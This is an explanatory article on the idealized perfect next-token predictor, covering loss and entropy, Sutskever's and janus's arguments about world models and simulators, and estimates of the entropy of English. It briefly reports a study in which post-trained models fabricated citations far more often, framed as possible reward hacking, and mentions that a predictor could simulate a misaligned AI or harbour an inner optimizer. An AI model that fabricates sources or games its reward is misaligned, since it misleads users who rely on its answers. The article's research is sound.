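# The perfect next-token predictor: what was inferred from it about language models, and how the inferences fared

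## What next-token training rewards, and what a perfect predictor would be

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the network in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next at each point in an enormous body of existing text. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The perfect next-token predictor is an imaginary end point of pretraining, a model that predicts its text as well as anything could. Writers on AI have reasoned from that end point to claims about real models, for instance that a good enough predictor must model the world behind the text or simulate the people who wrote it. Whether such claims hold depends a good deal on what the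 predictor is perfect at.

### Tokens, base models and assistants

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) briefly describes the steps that follow. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The network uses the last layer's state at the last position to predict the next token, and this prediction is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary.

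A language model can train on any text by predicting each token from the ones before it. In "The food was bland", it has to predict "food" after "The", "was" after "The food", and "bland" after "The food was". Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers, so *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, calls this training "self-supervised". After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens that really came next would have received higher probabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens in this way.

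A base model is one that has had this training and nothing more. The definition is a little loose in practice, since DeepSeek, for example, adds an objective that involves predicting several tokens ahead. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce more questions, because some documents contain lists of questions. OpenAI warns customers on its *davinci-002* page that such models "are not trained with instruction following".

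Post-training supplies what is missing, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favor the better of two candidate answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. For V4, DeepSeek repeated fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on the base model several times to get separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities. In that last step, the model learns to imitate other models instead of human text.

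### The loss and its floor

Pretraining needs a number that measures how bad a prediction was. If the model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its surprise is −log₂ q, in bits. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with 1/4 costs 2 bits, and one with 1/1024 costs 10. The loss is the average of this surprise over all the tokens of a text, and lower is better. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

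Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, use the example "The food was", which might continue with "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". Suppose these are the only continuations in some collection of restaurant reviews, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and that a model instead assigns them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Next word | True probability | Model's probability | Surprise for this model | Surprise for a model with the true probabilities |
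|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| expensive | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| bland | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Average over real reviews | | | 1.75 bits | 1.5 bits |

The averages use the true probabilities as weights, because those determine how often each word turns up. The model's loss is ½·2 + ¼·1 + ¼·2 = 1.75 bits. A model with the true probabilities would still have a loss of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits, since nobody can know which word a given reviewer will choose. This is the entropy of the next word, the lowest average loss any model can achieve. The other 0.25 bits of the model's loss come entirely from its incorrect probabilities.

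The same split works for any true distribution p and any model distribution q. Start from the loss, then subtract and add the same quantity, Σ p log p:

L = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy H(p), which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q), or KL divergence. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* explains the loss as the average number of bits per word needed to encode real text with a code designed for the model's probabilities. In the example, the model's code would give "expensive" a one-bit codeword and the other two words two bits each. Real reviews would then take an average of 1.75 bits a word, while the best code would take 1.5. The divergence is the difference, 0.25 bits a word, which comes from building the code on the wrong frequencies.

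The same relation holds on average over every context in the text, where the loss equals the average divergence plus the average entropy, as *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) sets out. Changing the weights cannot alter the entropy, so training lowers the loss only by lowering the divergence.

A model cannot reach the floor by exaggerating the probability of the most likely word. If it gives "delicious" 0.8 and each of the other two words 0.1, the loss is about 1.82 bits, which is worse than the original mistake and worse than giving all three words 1/3 (about 1.58 bits). If it gives "delicious" a probability of 1, the loss is infinite, because half of the reviews continue with a word to which the model gave probability zero.

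A short proof covers all the alternatives at once. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q/p for each word that can occur and average with weights p:

−D(p‖q) = Σ p ln (q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − 1 ≤ 0

(The sums run over the words that can occur, so Σ q is at most 1.) The divergence is thus never negative, and it is zero only if q = p for each of those words. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, as here, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

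### What the perfect predictor is perfect about

The perfect predictor is a model whose gap to the floor is zero on the text it is trained to predict. It remains uncertain about whatever the text leaves open, so after "The food was" its loss would still average 1.5 bits. Estimates of the floor for English as a whole have a long history. Saunshi and colleagues state the general result that the unique minimizer of the loss is the true conditional distribution, for every context that can occur in the training distribution. The training distribution is the source from which the training examples come, including how often each text occurs.

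They add that nobody can reach this optimum in practice, because training may fail to find the best weights, the text is finite, and the network may be unable to express the answer. A typical model condenses the context into a list of d numbers and scores each token in the vocabulary against that list. On the network's limits, they prove that when d is smaller than the vocabulary, even the best list need not reproduce the true probabilities. The probabilities it produces only have to match the true ones on d weighted sums, which are determined by how the model represents its vocabulary.

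A perfect predictor has to match the true source only in contexts that can occur. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of their next-symbol divergences after each possible opening, weighted by how often the true source produces that opening. If one position in a thousand follows "The food was", the error in the table adds 0.00025 bits to the average loss. A large error after a very rare opening can add less than that. An opening that never occurs has weight zero, so two predictors could both be perfect and give completely different continuations for it.

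Truth is also not part of the definition of a perfect predictor. If a tenth of the passages that raise some question go on to a wrong answer, the perfect predictor gives wrong answers a tenth of the probability, unless the preceding text helps distinguish careless writers from careful ones. It has to match the source, including its errors and how often they occur, so a different collection of text would have a different perfect predictor.

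The source is distinct from the documents that developers collected from it. A model that had memorized its training documents word for word would have almost no loss on them, far below the floor, but could still predict new documents from the same source badly. Researchers therefore measure loss on text that they kept out of training.

The definition of a perfect predictor specifies the next-token probabilities for each context, but not how a network computes them. In principle, a table listing every possible context with its probabilities would qualify, if anyone could build one. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that next-token prediction is the signal that shaped real networks, and does not describe the computation they ended up with. The essay adds that this computation probably amounts to a world model. That claim needs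 separate evidence, because the loss formula does not refer to a world.

### From prediction to generated text

A next-token predictor can generate text through repeated sampling. A program takes the model's probabilities for the token after "The food was", draws one token at random in proportion to them, appends it, and repeats with the longer text. This works because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, which is how *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets up its models. If "bland" has probability 1/4 and a full stop after "bland" has probability 1/2, the ending "bland." has probability 1/8. A perfect predictor gets every factor right, so it generates each text with the same probability as the source.

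The program has to pick each token at random, according to the predicted probabilities. If it always took the likeliest token, it would call the food delicious in every review, though half of the reviewers disagree.

Perfect and good predictors also behave differently when text is sampled from them. A perfect predictor gives no probability to a token that could not come next, so each sampled token leaves a text that its source might have produced, and its predictions remain correct. Only a strange prompt can take it outside the texts its source could produce. A real model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, because its output formula allows no zeros. Over a long enough sample, the sampled tokens can lead it into passages unlike anything it trained on, which training did little to prepare it for.

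*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) derives a practical check from the theory. The entropy of the text that an accurate model generates should be close to the model's loss on real text. The restaurant model fails this check because its loss would be 1.5 bits a word on its own reviews but is 1.75 on real ones. Passing the check is weaker evidence, since a model's text could have the right amount of unpredictability in the wrong places.

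### Which models can serve as tests

Everything so far concerns pretraining, but the assistants that people use have had much more training since, with a changing target. Pretraining minimizes the forward divergence D(p‖q), as *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves for whole sequences. This divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything the source can produce. DeepSeek's final merging step minimizes the reverse divergence, D(q‖p), with the specialist models in place of p. The reverse divergence heavily penalizes output that the specialists would hardly ever produce, but only modestly penalizes dropping some of their habits altogether.

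Post-training can change a model's behavior greatly. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to base models and to later training stages of the same models. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions. It lowered the rate in the three base models in the original design, but raised it in a fourth that was added later. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training improved some answers and made others worse. On average, it made the models' answers worse at telling human from AI-written German texts. It also corrected the answers of several base models that had done poorly at judging whether negated statements were true. A probe, which is a small classifier that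 reads a chosen fact out of a network's internal activity, could already recover the truth almost perfectly from those base models. So the behavior of an assistant, good or bad, is weak evidence about what next-token prediction produces.

The obvious remedy is to test base models, but the leading American companies do not release their latest ones. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) listed base models among the things that researchers often cannot get. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, includes two base models, both with openly available weights, but it includes Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol only in post-trained form. OpenAI sold access to two small base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but davinci-002's knowledge ends in September 2021, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives September 28, 2026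 as the shutdown date for both. Commenters on the forum post *Model access for third parties* recall that outsiders could easily get the base version of GPT-4, but that most did not want it because the assistant was so much more useful. Their account is from memory, but it makes commercial sense.

Unlike most developers of large models, DeepSeek offers the base version of V4-Flash for download. The company estimated that its V4 assistant was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, so the open base models are fairly current. There are also a fair number of them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of how developers document pretraining, covers 41 selected models from 17 families. Of these, 27 have only open weights, and 14 have developers who also released more of the materials behind the model.

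Most tests of the claims about perfect prediction therefore use open base models or small networks that researchers train from scratch for a single experiment. The small networks differ greatly from a commercial assistant in size and training data, but researchers can train them on text from a source so simple that they can calculate the true next-token probabilities and the floor on the loss.

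## What people concluded from the perfect predictor

The definition of a perfect predictor does not specify how it computes its probabilities, but several writers have drawn strong conclusions about what such a model would have to contain. Two well-known examples come from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist, and janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

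### Sutskever: text as a projection of the world

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever explained pretraining to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. He said that a network trained to predict the next word seems only to learn statistical correlations in text, but that to learn them really well, it has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text", as NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him. He called the text a projection of the world. (A projection, like a shadow, keeps some features of the original and loses others.) According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he added that the network learns more and more about people, their motivations and their situations, and that more accurate prediction gives it a sharper picture of all this.

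His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the criminal, and the text stops just before the name. Anyone who can predict the next word has understood the plot.

This rested on an idea from OpenAI's early days, that anything that compresses data very well must extract its hidden structure. A lower loss means a shorter code for the text, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. Sutskever's evidence was an experiment in which OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Once its predictions were good enough, the researchers found a single neuron whose activity corresponded to the review's sentiment, though the network had been trained only to predict characters. He also made the case for compression in a talk at Berkeley, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains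 the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarizes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the worry with Sutskever that a model which learns to predict people might match them but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that to predict a token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that since this reality includes people's thoughts and feelings, a good enough predictor should be able to guess what someone with far greater mental ability would do, even if no such person exists. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

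### janus: simulators and simulacra

In the essay "Simulators" (September 2022), janus asked what would happen if the loss on unseen text kept falling without limit. janus reasoned that such a model would have to pick up every regularity that text contains, from everyday common sense to the way people pursue their goals. People could talk with such a model and mistake it for a human. With the right prompt, they could get a version of any real or fictional person in the training text, or of people who could have been in it.

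Earlier writing on AI risk had mostly discussed agents, which choose actions to achieve a goal, and sometimes oracles, which give true answers to questions. In janus's view, GPT-style models are neither, because pretraining never scores the consequences of their output and rewards predicting a false statement wherever the text is likely to continue with one. janus proposed the word "simulator" for a model that learns to match a source by predicting it, and can then generate new sequences token by token. The simulation objective is to match the source's rule for moving from each state of the text to the next. The closer a model gets to that rule, the harder its samples are to tell from real text.

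A simulacrum is a character or process that appears in the generated text. The simulator is like the laws of physics, and simulacra are like the things that obey them. When a student fails an exam, people attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics govern everything the student does. Similarly, a wrong answer in a generated dialogue may reflect the character who gives it, and a different prompt might produce a better-informed character.

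This separation led janus to the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Bereska and Gavves (2023) point out in *Taming Simulators* that a story needs adversaries for its hero, so a good predictor generates them too. The model could also simulate a misaligned AI, if the prompt makes that AI's words the likely continuation. The thesis assumes that the trained model aims only at prediction, which would be false if the network contained an inner optimizer with another objective.

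Bereska and Gavves also condensed the view into a "simulator hypothesis", according to which a model trained for text prediction "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation if optimized sufficiently strongly". janus was more careful, allowing that some of the necessary predictions may be too hard for current methods to learn, and that the irreducible entropy may be too high because the documents and the context available to the model lack the information it would need. Most text is also consistent with many possible causes, since a few pages reveal little of what led the writer to the next word. And if the training text covers only some situations, several "laws of physics" may fit it equally well but give different predictions for the rest.

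### The argument in four steps

The route from the perfect predictor to claims about real models has four steps:

1. A model with no gap to the floor gives the true probabilities on its training distribution.
2. A model that gives the true probabilities must do so by a computation that resembles the process behind the text.
3. Real training brings models close to this limit.
4. What is true on the training distribution is also true for prompts unlike the training text.

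The claim about true probabilities follows from the proof that the divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. It also holds approximately when the divergence is small. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, two distributions with a divergence of D nats differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability they give to any set of outcomes. If a model's divergence from the true distribution averages 0.02 nats per token, the probability it gives to the next word being a verb, for example, is off by at most 0.1 on average.

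### Same probabilities, different computation

A perfect predictor's computation need not resemble the process that produced the text, because different procedures can have identical outputs. Suppose a clerk writes lines that each contain a number n and the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and finds each sum by adding the numbers one at a time. For n = 100, the clerk performs 99 additions and writes 5050. A predictor that computes n(n+1)/2 gets the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. It predicts these lines as well as any predictor could, without following the clerk's procedure. The example counts against the claim that a predictor must simulate the writer, but much less against the claim that it must represent what the writer is writing about, because this predictor still computes the sum.

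*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divergence inside neural networks. The team used small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its color, so running one on every coordinate draws a picture. Each internal neuron also draws its own picture, which lets researchers see everything the network does. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolved networks step by step with no fixed target. The team then used ordinary training to make another network draw the same skull.

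The two networks produced the same outputs but had very different internals. The evolved network came close to having one component per feature of the image, while the trained network had split single features across disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together. Varying individual weights came much closer to changing one underlying concept at a time in the evolved network than in the trained one. These are toy networks that each draw a single image, and it is a hypothesis that large language models are disorganized in the same way. But they are enough to show that networks can differ internally in ways no test of their outputs would reveal, because these two agree on every input they could ever receive.

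### The compression reply

A defender can answer that such examples don't account for the size of real networks. With unlimited room, a predictor could be a table of contexts and probabilities, but real networks are far smaller than their training data. They cannot store the text, so they have to find the regularities that generate it.

Measurements support the premise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which a model can only memorize. They measured how many bits a model had stored by how much it shortened the best possible code for the strings, and enlarged the dataset until the total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' numerical precision raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

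The same paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits each, those parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Even if every token carried only one bit, the text would need about 500 times that capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower rate, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for another family of networks. At that rate, the shortfall would be larger.

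When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual examples until their capacity was full. With more data than that, they memorized less and began to learn reusable patterns. This is good evidence that limited size leads a network to learn such patterns.

Good compression does not show that a model has learned the process behind the text. A heuristic, a shortcut that gives right answers on familiar inputs without representing that process, also takes up little room. In the clerk's lines, the last digit of the sum repeats in a cycle of twenty as n increases, so a list of twenty digits predicts it for every n. The list compresses the last digits very well but contains no sums. Compression favors whatever saves the most bits for the space it takes, which may be a faithful model of the subject, a collection of shortcuts, or some of each.

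### The cost of a literal simulation

The shortest description of a process can also take a huge amount of computation to run. The laws of physics are compact, but nobody can use them to compute what a room full of people will do next. A network has only a few dozen layers to compute each token, whether the next word is "the" or the name of a murderer. One critic of "Simulators" objected that a model could reach a perfect loss by simulating the whole Earth, including the writing of its own training data, but that this would need enormous amounts of computation, and nothing close to that happens inside GPT-4. A predictor also can't always produce the text the way its writer did, because text is sometimes harder to predict than to write.

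The essay's defenders replied that janus never meant a literal simulation. They took "simulation" to mean the process of generating text, in which the text so far is the state and the model supplies the rule for the next step. On this view, language models resemble GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that forecasts the weather using patterns learned from past weather. Weather offices instead divide the atmosphere into many small cells and compute how they interact, which takes far more computation.

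That reply meets the objection but gives up much of the conclusion. Anyone can sample text from a very poor model in exactly the same way, so calling a network a "simulator" in this sense implies nothing about its internals. Claims about world models require an intermediate assumption, that the network keeps track of parts of the world in as much detail as helps it predict text. This is plausible because a rough model of a character's beliefs needs far less computation than a model of a brain, but whether networks do this has to be tested by experiment.

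### How close real training gets

janus set aside the question of whether current methods can approach the limit, and no theorem settles it. Part of the difficulty is that the average loss says little about rare but important predictions. Suppose that Sutskever's novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally plausible suspects. A reader who has understood nothing pays 3 bits of surprise at the murderer's name, and a reader who has solved the case pays almost none. Over the whole book, the difference is 0.00003 bits per token. A model could therefore be extremely close to the floor and still fail the test that was supposed to show what good prediction requires.

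Sutskever's account had become more guarded by November 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, his second interview with Patel, he still described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he also said pretraining is very difficult to reason about, because it is hard to know how a model relies on its data, and a mistake might come from something the data happened to support poorly. He said the supply of data is finite, and he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

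### Prompts unlike the training text

A predictor that is perfect on its training distribution is not guaranteed to be right outside it. If the clerk's lines never go above n = 1,000, a predictor that always uses the formula and one that uses it up to 1,000 but answers 0 after that both have no gap. janus gave the same caveat, that several laws can fit the same data. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a related case, in which two internal representations match on everything observed but disagree about what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the causes.

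janus observed that most prompts that produce coherent text never appear in the training documents. The guarantee still covers a new prompt if the source might have produced it, which is often true of a new sentence in ordinary English.

Sutskever's imaginary wise person is a harder case, because ordinary people wrote the documents that introduce a speaker as the wisest person alive. A perfect predictor continues such a document as its author did, with an ordinary person's idea of great wisdom. To produce something wiser, a model would have to extrapolate beyond what the loss rewards, and the loss alone does not determine how.

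Extrapolation can still work. janus cited the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learned from recordings of random behavior and could then produce behavior that was among the best achieved with that kind of training. On the other side, Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Kumar and colleagues suggest a possible reason. A network that stores a general principle in separate fragments, each tied to familiar contexts, may fail to apply it where training examples are sparse, such as at the edges of human knowledge.

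### What text leaves out about meaning

The caveat that different causes can produce the same text now has a formal counterpart. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, August 2026) proves a limit on how well anyone can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a thought experiment in which an octopus listens in on an undersea cable between two people and never sees the world they are talking about.

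In their model, a speaker has a meaning M in mind and chooses an utterance U in a context C. The context is everything apart from the current utterance, including the physical surroundings and the earlier conversation. A human listener has both U and C. A text-only system has only U, from which it computes some internal representation, and a decoder then tries to read M out of that representation. The uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning splits into two parts:

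H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is the information about the meaning that only the context can supply. If there are K possible meanings and p is the probability that the decoder finds the right one, then

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log(K − 1)

Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and is at most 1 bit. The inequality is based on Fano's inequality, a classical result relating the chance of a correct guess to the remaining uncertainty. The inequality here holds for every representation, so it applies even with unlimited text and a perfect learner.

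Cheng and Cotterell borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to tell a coworker to bring one. Suppose the builder never shouts anything else, and means one of four things equally often: bring a slab, take one away, watch out for one, or count them. The word then leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, and with K = 4 the bound is p ≤ 1/4, the success rate of guessing. But the coworker, who can see the building site, may have no doubt about what the builder means.

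A second theorem covers continuous meanings such as colors, where a decoder succeeds if it gets within a chosen distance ε of the intended meaning. The proof places as many points as possible in the space of meanings, each at least 2ε from the others. A decoder that always gets within ε of the intended meaning could tell these points apart, so the limit for a finite list of meanings applies.

The model assumes that speaker and listener share the same context, and it covers a single one-way message, so the listener cannot ask what the speaker meant. The main theorems also require either a finite set of meanings or a bounded space of them, though an appendix extends the result to unbounded spaces.

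The tests on natural language used the internal activity of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One test was to identify the intended pronoun in about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which omit it. Under the theorem, accuracy could not exceed about 93%. A simple rule that copied the pronoun when it was present and guessed "I" when it was missing scored 85%, and the models did not do considerably better. The other test used nearly 39,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes a color and another picks it out of three. The theorem's limit for recovering the color to within the chosen distance was 70%, and every model stayed below it. Larger models might come closer to both limits.

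How much this limits a language model depends on how much of the context is in writing. The decoder in the theorem sees one utterance and none of the earlier conversation. A model reading a long document has all the preceding pages, which may resolve what is ambiguous in an isolated sentence. Cheng and Cotterell leave the limits for such inputs to future work. They also note that text-only models can infer intentions well when the wording carries most of the meaning. These models still cannot recover information that is in neither the sentence nor the surrounding text, such as where the builder was pointing.

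## How much of English remains unpredicted

The argument from the perfect predictor to real models assumes that training brings a model's loss close to the minimum possible. Anyone with a model can measure its loss on unseen text, but the minimum depends on the true probabilities of English, which nobody knows. Since 1951, people have therefore had to estimate the minimum indirectly.

### Shannon's guessing game

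Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) began with tables of letter frequencies, treating English as 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry 4.76 bits. Accounting for how often each one occurs lowers this to 4.03 bits. Using the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.32, and using those of triples lowers it to about 3.1. The tables went no further, so Shannon turned to people, who know a great deal about English that they could not write down as probabilities.

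In the game, a person guesses each letter of an unfamiliar passage in turn, continuing until they get it right. In one passage of 102 symbols, a subject got 79 right on the first guess and needed more than five guesses only eight times. Shannon pointed out that the list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from the counts alone.

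The counts do not fix the entropy exactly. Suppose a subject finds three quarters of the letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. Perhaps every letter was a choice between two candidates with odds of 3 to 1, which would mean 0.81 bits per letter. Or perhaps half the letters were certain and the other half were coin flips, which gives the same counts but only 0.5 bits. Shannon proved that the truth lies between these two extremes. If qᵢ is the share of letters that the subject finds on guess i, and F is the entropy of the next letter given the letters already known, then

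Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The main experiment used 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. These are some of the results, with the bounds in bits per letter. Shannon calculated the first two rows from frequency tables.

| Letters already known | Right on the first guess | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
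| 7 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The familiar figure of about one bit per letter comes from the last row. The rise between 7 and 14 letters is noise, because extra context cannot make text less predictable on average, and each of the lower rows comes from only 100 predictions. The upper bound holds for any guesser, but the lower bound holds only for someone who always tries letters in order from most to least likely. Shannon thought, based only on "rough calculations", that slack elsewhere in the formula made up for human mistakes. He also warned that figures for longer stretches of text would be more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

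### Bets and bigger samples

A guess count does not record how confident the guesser was. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next symbol instead, spreading their money over all 27. If the bets pay 27 to 1 and a gambler has put a share b of the money on the symbol that comes next, the money is multiplied by 27b. The gambler's surprise is −log₂ b, as for a language model, so the growth of the money over a passage gives the gambler's average surprise. At an average of 1.3 bits per symbol, the money grows about elevenfold with each symbol.

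Cover and King's twelve subjects bet on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography, with results from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two others bet on 220 characters of a psychology book and got 1.26 and 1.30. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report these figures in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*. They tried to run the betting game online, but most people gave up before finishing. The researchers returned to guessing and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

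Shannon's only subject was apparently his wife. Ren and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their own data to see how inaccurate a small experiment could be. With 100 sessions, most estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, and the average was about 0.07 bits lower than with 1,000 sessions. A small sample tends to miss rare, surprising letters, which makes English look more predictable than it is.

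The entropy of a language is a limit, the uncertainty that remains as the known text becomes infinitely long. Ren and colleagues had enough data for only 70 characters of known text, so they fitted curves to the upper bounds and extended them. One type of curve led to 1.39 bits, another to 1.35 and a third to 1.57, which is too high because the upper bound at 70 characters was already 1.41. Their final estimate, 1.22, uses the first type of curve and only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter. Choosing those sessions favors skilled guessers, but also easy sentences and luck, so the estimate may be somewhat low for the newspaper text as a whole. They also could not rule out that the limit is zero.

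In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Matt Mahoney used models of known entropy to estimate where the true value falls between Shannon's bounds, and concluded that the entropy of English is at most 1.1 bits per character. By 2019 a neural network had reached a loss of 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols. The comparison with people is rough because the texts differ. But a guessing game measures only how well its players predict, and machines were starting to predict better.

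### The constant in scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that the loss follows a straight line against model size when both are on logarithmic scales. Such a line has no floor. If it continued forever, the loss would approach zero. Later that year Tom Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law with an added constant to several kinds of data, and in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used this formula for text:

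L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the measured losses. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero, leaving only E, the "irreducible loss". E can be read as the entropy of language, and *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bases a forecast of AI progress on that reading.

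E is an extrapolation, though, and it depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose the measured losses at sizes 1, 10 and 100 are close to 3, 2.67 and 2.38. The curves 3/N^0.05 and 1 + 2/N^0.08 both fit these losses, but as N grows the first falls toward zero and the second toward 1. They differ by at most about 0.01 between sizes 1 and 100, and by less than 0.03 at size 1,000, so slightly noisy measurements could not show which floor is right.

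The tokenizer also matters, because E is a loss per token. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted the characters per token in a collection of poetry and got 3.93 with one tokenizer and 3.59 with another. The same floor in bits per character would be 9% higher per token with the first tokenizer. Converting to loss per character corrects for this, but not for the dependence on data. Web pages, novels and program code have different entropies, so E changes with the mixture and with how thoroughly the developers cleaned it. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that Hoffmann's fit applies only to the models and data in that study.

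Finally, E includes whatever the models could not learn at any size. If each model sees only the last few thousand tokens, for example, any loss that earlier text could have removed counts as irreducible.

### Predictability over thousands of characters

Scheibner and colleagues measured how much earlier text helps prediction by playing Shannon's game with four language models instead of people. Three were the released models OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B. The team trained the fourth, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on at least a hundred times less data and with no post-training. For each length of preceding context, they averaged the surprise at the next token over 30,000 strings from C4, a large collection of web text, and converted the result to bits per character. They call this the code length.

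With 100 characters of context, the code length was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested, with no sign of leveling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The fourth, the team's own, did somewhat worse and could not handle contexts quite as long, but its code length showed the same decline. English Wikipedia also kept getting more predictable well beyond 1,000 characters of context.

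If each character depended directly on only the previous 500, for example, the code length would stop falling once the context reached 500 characters. Its continued decline is therefore evidence of direct dependencies across nearly 10,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues consider another explanation, that a long text gradually reveals a hidden property shared by the whole text, much as a reader becomes surer of its subject. The code length would then level off at the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows that property. Web text showed no such leveling, so under this explanation the remaining uncertainty would have to be less than half a bit per character.

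A check that uses no language model supports the same conclusion. The team counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and calculated how much knowing one character helps predict the other. In the web text, this amount was tiny but still measurable at distances of thousands of characters, and each tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only about a quarter.

As context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost certain, which accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty. The other half came from a gradual decline across the remaining tokens. Some of the certainty may come from memorization, because the team's own model trained on a filtered part of C4 and the other models probably trained on some of the same pages. The team's collections also include dated BBC news articles, which allow tests on text too recent for a model to have trained on.

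OLMo 2's code lengths were much longer on poetry from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, than on web text, and they seemed to reach a real plateau, though the strings were only 2,048 tokens long, or about 8,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the differences between genres come from the texts themselves or from how much of each genre the models had trained on.

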